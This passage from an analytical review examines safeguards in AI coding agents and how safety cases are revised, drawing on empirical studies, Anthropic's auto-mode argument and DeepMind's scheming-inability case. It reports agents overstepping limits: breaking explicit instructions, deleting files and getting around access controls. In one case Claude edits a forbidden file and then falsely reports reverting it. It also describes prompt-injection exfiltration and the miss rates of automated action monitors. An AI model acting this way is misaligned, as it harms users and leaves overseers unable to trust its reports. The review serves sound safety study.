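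Hu also found that every project with container isolation had policy-enforcement software, compared with 23% of the others. This fits the idea that teams adopt strong controls together, but the summary statistics can't be right. Hu defines "support" as the share of projects with both features and reports 0.89, although only 83% of the projects have isolation of any kind. Hu also reports a "lift" of 3.4, meaning that the features occur together 3.4 times as often as chance would predict, but the percentages for container isolation give a lift of about 2.1.

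The sample has other limits. Of its 70 projects, 67 are open source, and the analysis of Claude Code relied partly on a leaked copy of its source code. Sixteen of the 70 are variants of OpenClaw or related projects, so one team's choice may count several times. Hu describes the search as systematic but not exhaustive.

In September, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents*, examined how 157 open-source projects control and test their agents. Each project had at least 100 GitHub stars in May. Reviewers read the code, settings, documentation and tests, using automated searches and AI summaries that they checked by hand.

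In 156 of the 157 projects, the agent could affect systems outside the project through the network. Of those 156, 92% had some form of approval or login check, but only 65% had rules about which actions were allowed. About 30% of the projects that could run commands had no sandbox or similar isolation. The counts show whether a control exists somewhere in the code, not whether it works or covers every route.

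Testing was weaker. Most projects had ordinary software tests (87%) and tests related to security or safety (61%), but only eight (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The reviewers identified 45 projects in which outside content could influence a sensitive action, and apparently all but one of these (97.8%) lacked such tests. That count is probably too low, since most agents read files, web pages or tool results written by other people.

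Dai and colleagues did not measure agreement between reviewers, because they developed their categories during the analysis. Their sample is skewed toward popular projects and contains many coding and browser agents. At least five of the projects, including Codex, OpenHands and Gemini CLI, are also in Hu's sample, so the two samples are not independent.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, studied failures instead of controls. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 repositories for coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used three language models to narrow these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. In two validation rounds of 30 and 39 issues, the reviewers' agreement (kappa) was 0.93 and 1.00.

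The most common problem was breaking an explicit instruction or constraint, which occurred in 221 of the 547 issues (40%), followed by destructive actions such as deleting files (134) and getting around access controls (100). An issue could fall into several categories. In one issue, a developer told Claude to add new code without changing existing code. Claude changed a settings file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly said it had reversed the change. Al Hasan and Biswas rated the severity of 326 issues as high or critical.

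This supports the view that instructions are poor barriers, but it doesn't show how often they fail, because people don't file issues when an agent follows an instruction. The same problem affects the finding that bug fixing and setup tasks accounted for more than 65% of the failures. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that permission to change a system makes failure more likely, but they acknowledge that their data can't give failure rates by task. Developers may ask agents to fix bugs more often than to do anything else.

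The choice of repositories also affects the study's findings about harnesses, the software surrounding the model. Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks because most of the issues there concerned that software and not the model. Yet when they looked for the source of 15 failures, they attributed six to the harness. Including the frameworks might have given harness design a larger role. Most of the confirmed issues came from a few actively used tools, particularly Claude Code, which reflects their popularity and doesn't show that they are less safe than others.

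### Where code and written reasons differ

Both the code studies and the teams' own documents show that a control often covers only one of several routes to the same ability. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes in 152 of the 157 projects. Claude Code's WebFetch and the outside tools that users connected to Codex are documented examples.

Decision records seldom report how often prompt injection attacks succeed. Few projects have prompt injection tests, which suggests that most teams never measured this, although some may keep their tests private.

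Code can mislead readers when a control is present but off. In a table of example projects, Hu labels the safety mechanisms of both OpenClaw and Claude Code "Enterprise". A reader needs OpenClaw's documentation to know that its sandbox and approval prompts are off by default, and the policy to know why the maintainers think that is acceptable.

Going without security logs is the clearest example of a common practice that the records don't explain. Two-fifths of Hu's projects keep no such logs, but no team in the table published a decision to omit them. Anthropic's retrospective discusses monitoring as a problem that customers pointed out, not as a choice the company had weighed. Teams may never have made a decision about logs, since a project has none until someone builds them.

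The omission matters because a team can use logs to check whether an assumption holds in use. OpenAI uses logs of its staff's work with Codex to see how often the network sandbox blocks an action or prompts for approval, and where the settings need adjusting. Without such logs, a team can't easily tell whether a safeguard stops attacks, interrupts harmless work or is never triggered.

Code can also include protections that the documentation doesn't mention. The descriptions of some projects Hu examined suggested that agents could create further agents without limit, but the code capped the number of levels or prevented the repetition. If nobody recorded the reason, a later developer can't tell whether the cap was meant to control costs or contain a hijacked agent, and may remove it to support a larger task.

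## How safety arguments are revised

A safety case links each safeguard to the claim it supports, so a developer who wanted to remove an unexplained cap on how many subagents an agent can create could first check which claims depend on it. Few agent projects write anything this formal, but a reader who separates the parts of their arguments can see which part a team changed when it revised its design.

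### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) builds a small safety case for an insulin pump. The claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context specifies which pump is meant, what routine use is according to the user's guide, and how low each risk has to be. The argument is that the makers have dealt with every hazard on a list, which at first contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Evidence, such as test results, has to support the claim about each hazard.

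Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt any step in a safety argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give reason to believe a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only give reason to doubt it. Suppose an argument claims that the list of a medical pump's hazards is complete. A report of an allergic reaction to the pump's materials would rebut that claim if the list omits that hazard. Learning that nobody with medical experience helped write the list would undercut the claim, even if no hazard turned out to be missing.

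*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to deal with a defeater. A team can refute it with evidence, concede it and change the argument or the system, or accept it as a residual doubt. The pump's makers worried that users might modify the device, and refuted this with tests showing it was tamper-proof. They could not refute the allergy report, so they added allergic reactions to the list and had to show they had controlled that risk too.

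Hawkins advises teams to keep a record of the challenges they have answered, because without it a later reader can't see why the team chose one argument over another. Teams keep superseded decision records for much the same reason. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a format for recording doubts, or "defeaters", in which the team also writes down why it dismissed each one and what it assumed, so that reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change. The paper warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more rigorous than it is.

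### The danger of confirming a conclusion

Safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, car, medical, defense and other organizations later adopted them.

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case had taken about four years to complete. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published the Nimrod Review in 2009. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew it existed. London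 Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave also drew attention to what the safety researcher Tim Kelly calls the "apologetic safety case", in which a team explains away a defect to avoid a costly redesign. A typical sentence is "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..."

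The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticized safety cases, arguing that they encourage confirmation bias because teams start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for support. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the method but calling the documents "risk cases" and giving the people who operate the equipment a major role in writing them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks teams to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and describes building a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. Hawkins has developers stop after each step of the argument to list possible challenges, and also requires an independent review because developers may still go easy on their own work.

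Nobody has shown that these remedies work. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede that little serious research has examined whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same effort. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, so this concession goes against their own interest. They reject the objection that teams write safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the concern about confirmation bias credible.

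Outside reviewers can find counterexamples to a safety argument's premises. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) cites two accidents against this premise. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

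The CrowdStrike failure is a stronger rebuttal than Knight Capital's loss, which fell well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both accidents were mistakes, while DeepMind was concerned with sabotage. But the CrowdStrike failure still shows that a single change can get through normal controls and do severe damage without skilled concealment.

### Claude Code's argument before and after August 2026

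The table puts Anthropic's argument for auto mode, Claude Code's automatic review of actions, into the form of a safety case. This structure is an interpretation, since Anthropic did not set out its argument this way, and the wording of the claims is reconstructed from its articles.

| Part | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Auto mode is safe enough to offer as an option | Auto mode is safe enough to be the default |
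| Comparison | Mainly a user who skips all checks | An average user who answers prompts |
| Argument | A separate model blocks dangerous actions the user did not authorize | The same, and prompts stop few dangerous actions |
| Evidence | Anthropic's tests on real and artificial actions | A study of paid testers, flagged real sessions and two outside evaluations |
| Context | A preview, preferably in an isolated environment | New sessions on several plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise |
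| Accepted doubt | The check may be worse than a careful reviewer | The check can still miss dangerous actions |

In March, Anthropic still called asking for every approval "a safe default". Claude Code therefore had two safety arguments, one for people who kept the approval prompts and one for people who chose auto mode. Anthropic made auto mode generally available on 10 July, and a month later it applied the second argument to most people who had never chosen a mode.

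The safeguard changed less than the claim. In August, Anthropic described "hard denies", a category of actions that the check should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the user's systems. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The main weakness in March was that the check too readily treated something the user had said as permission. Hard denies partly address this, because permission no longer counts for those actions. Anthropic also listed a scan for hidden instructions among its recent improvements, but it had already described such a scan in March, so the scan does little to explain the stronger claim.

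The comparison changed most. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a template for claims that a new system is at least as safe as an old one. The team measures the difference in risk,

Δ = R(new system) − R(comparator)

and shows, allowing for statistical uncertainty, that Δ is no larger than a margin δ. It also has to justify its choice of comparator.

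In Anthropic's tester study, the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed about 86%, so Δ, the check's miss rate minus the person's, was about −75 percentage points. If a careful developer would have missed only 5% of the same commands, Δ for that developer would be +6 points, and auto mode would be less safe than their own review. Whether the check meets the claim therefore depends on the user.

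Anthropic justified its baseline with data on how people used Claude Code. For example, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost any command. This is good evidence that many users weren't reviewing every command, but it is little evidence of how carefully the others read their prompts.

The margin can also lower a standard without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues describe a government trial that replaced one of two people assessing bids for contracts with an AI system. In 200 artificial cases, the mixed pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, slightly less than the 3.0% for pairs of people. But the trial's limit was 5%. If that was the permitted increase, mixed pairs could have been inconsistent in 8% of cases and still passed as "no worse". If it was a limit on the total, they could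 have passed at close to 5%, which is still clearly worse than 3.0%.

### Four kinds of revision

A team can add a safeguard without changing its safety claim. After attackers' instructions got files out of Claude Cowork through an approved site, Anthropic added a check on which account the traffic belonged to and continued to claim that Cowork's boundary would keep a user's files in. This kind of revision is the easiest to recognize as learning, because anyone can repeat the original attack and see whether it fails. A better test would also include close variants, such as attacks through the other approved sites that Anthropic's new check didn't cover.

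OpenClaw's maintainers narrowed their safety claim each time they added an exclusion to their security policy. This is an improvement if the broader claim was never true, since users can then add their own protection, but it lowers the safety standard if people keep relying on the broader claim. OpenClaw's trust page encouraged that reliance by stating that nothing was out of scope. Readers can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the product's defaults and advertising narrowed along with the policy, and whether users changed how they ran the product.

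The Model Context Protocol's maintainers openly accepted a risk in July 2026. Their new check on which login server has replied doesn't apply if the server neither sends the field the check needs nor advertises support for it. The maintainers said they expected to make the field mandatory later, so the exception looks temporary, but they set no date. If it survives several more versions after most servers support the field, it will look like a lowered standard. The maintainers also did not estimate the risk. Barrett and colleagues faulted DeepMind for the same omission, and for not explaining why the risks were acceptable, when it listed doubts about its own case.

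In the Claude Code case, which is the hardest to judge, Anthropic changed the standard of comparison. It had learned that prompts protect typical users poorly, but the new standard was lower for careful users who had never changed their settings.

Anthropic could settle how much this matters with better evidence. It could rerun its March test of real overeager actions with more cases and publish the new result beside the old one. It could also randomly assign new accounts to permission prompts or auto mode, then compare how often each group suffers serious harm that nobody asked for. This would remove the main weakness of its data from real sessions, in which users had chosen their own mode. Separate results for users who often refuse prompts would show whether careful users had lost protection.

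### Normalization of deviance

A series of individually reasonable revisions can produce a safety argument the team would once have rejected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this pattern in a 1996 book on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had expected the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets to come back undamaged. When some came back eroded, the engineers analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the next flight. Each safe return made the next bad result easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and stressed that the people involved were largely following their organization's rules.

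Haddon-Cave applied the phrase to the Nimrod, whose fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s "did not ring alarm bells". The phrase also describes approval fatigue fairly well, since each harmless command a user approves makes the next approval easier. It may also describe Anthropic's own behavior, as the company said that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude access that it would have refused outright a year before.

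There are good objections to applying Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance here. The engineers Vaughan studied had a clear standard, because the design called for undamaged seals, but agent builders have no agreed standard to deviate from. Claude Code's original prompts were a cautious first guess that soon stopped working as intended. The label also depends on hindsight, since people will probably describe the same decisions as well-founded confidence if Claude's wider access never causes a disaster. Anthropic also said it widened access because training and safeguards had improved.

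Writing down each change does little to prevent normalization if reviewers ask only whether the latest step is small. NASA's engineers documented the damage and presented their reasons for flying at formal reviews. Their example weakens another defense of Anthropic, which is that it announced its changes and published data, while normalization usually means a drift that nobody notices.

Vaughan's account is therefore more useful as a warning about method than as a judgment of any of these teams. It suggests comparing a design with the original standard as well as the previous version, and checking whether the team has ever tightened a limit after a near miss. Claude-sandbox's maintainers tightened a limit in June 2026, when they blocked access to internal networks.

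### Safety cases that change during operation

A safety case can also go out of date without anyone deciding to revise it. Lee and colleagues point out that when a company's product depends on another firm's model, that model may change without notice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's surroundings can change between sessions and even during one.

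*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the idea of a dynamic safety case, which a team keeps updating with evidence from operation. The idea predates the current generation of agents. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For a coding agent, a team might claim that its automatic check misses no more than one in ten dangerous actions, test the check every week, and reopen the safety case if it misses more.

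Researchers have since adapted the idea to advanced AI models. One system that Lee and colleagues review links claims to live measurements and partly automates revision, though its designers demonstrated it only on a template about cyberattack capabilities. Lee and colleagues offer their own pattern for updates, in which the team making a change shows that it controlled the change, that the new version did not perform significantly worse than the old one, and that indicators stayed within limits the team had declared in advance.

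The comparison with the old version is a weak safeguard on its own. With only 52 test cases, as in Anthropic's March test, the number of misses would have to double from nine to 18 for the change to be significant on a standard statistical test. Smaller declines would pass, and several in a row could add up to a large one while each version looked about as good as the last, which is the pattern Vaughan described. The limits declared in advance protect against this, provided the team doesn't move them whenever a version fails.

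Practice is well behind these proposals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a case after release. According to the Singapore document, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now commits providers of the riskiest models to keep assessing them once they are on the market. That commitment applies to model providers and wouldn't cover a small project such as claude-sandbox.

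A published safety case can still leave out important information. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's, they couldn't tell whether it had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. They also wanted the case to say how long it would remain valid and why, because DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that the case said the model lacked. They recommended adding an argument about what behavior would invalidate the case. Their review took six people about a day a week for three months and covered only one round of comments. By comparison, auto mode went from preview to default in less than five months.

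Anthropic already collects the kind of data that a continuously updated safety case would need, including an internal incident log and records of flagged sessions. But it published its main results at two product milestones and used different tests each time, so outsiders can't track a single measurement from one to the other. Within a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total. The August announcement doesn't set a similar limit for the default, such as a miss rate at which Anthropic would bring back the prompts for everyone.
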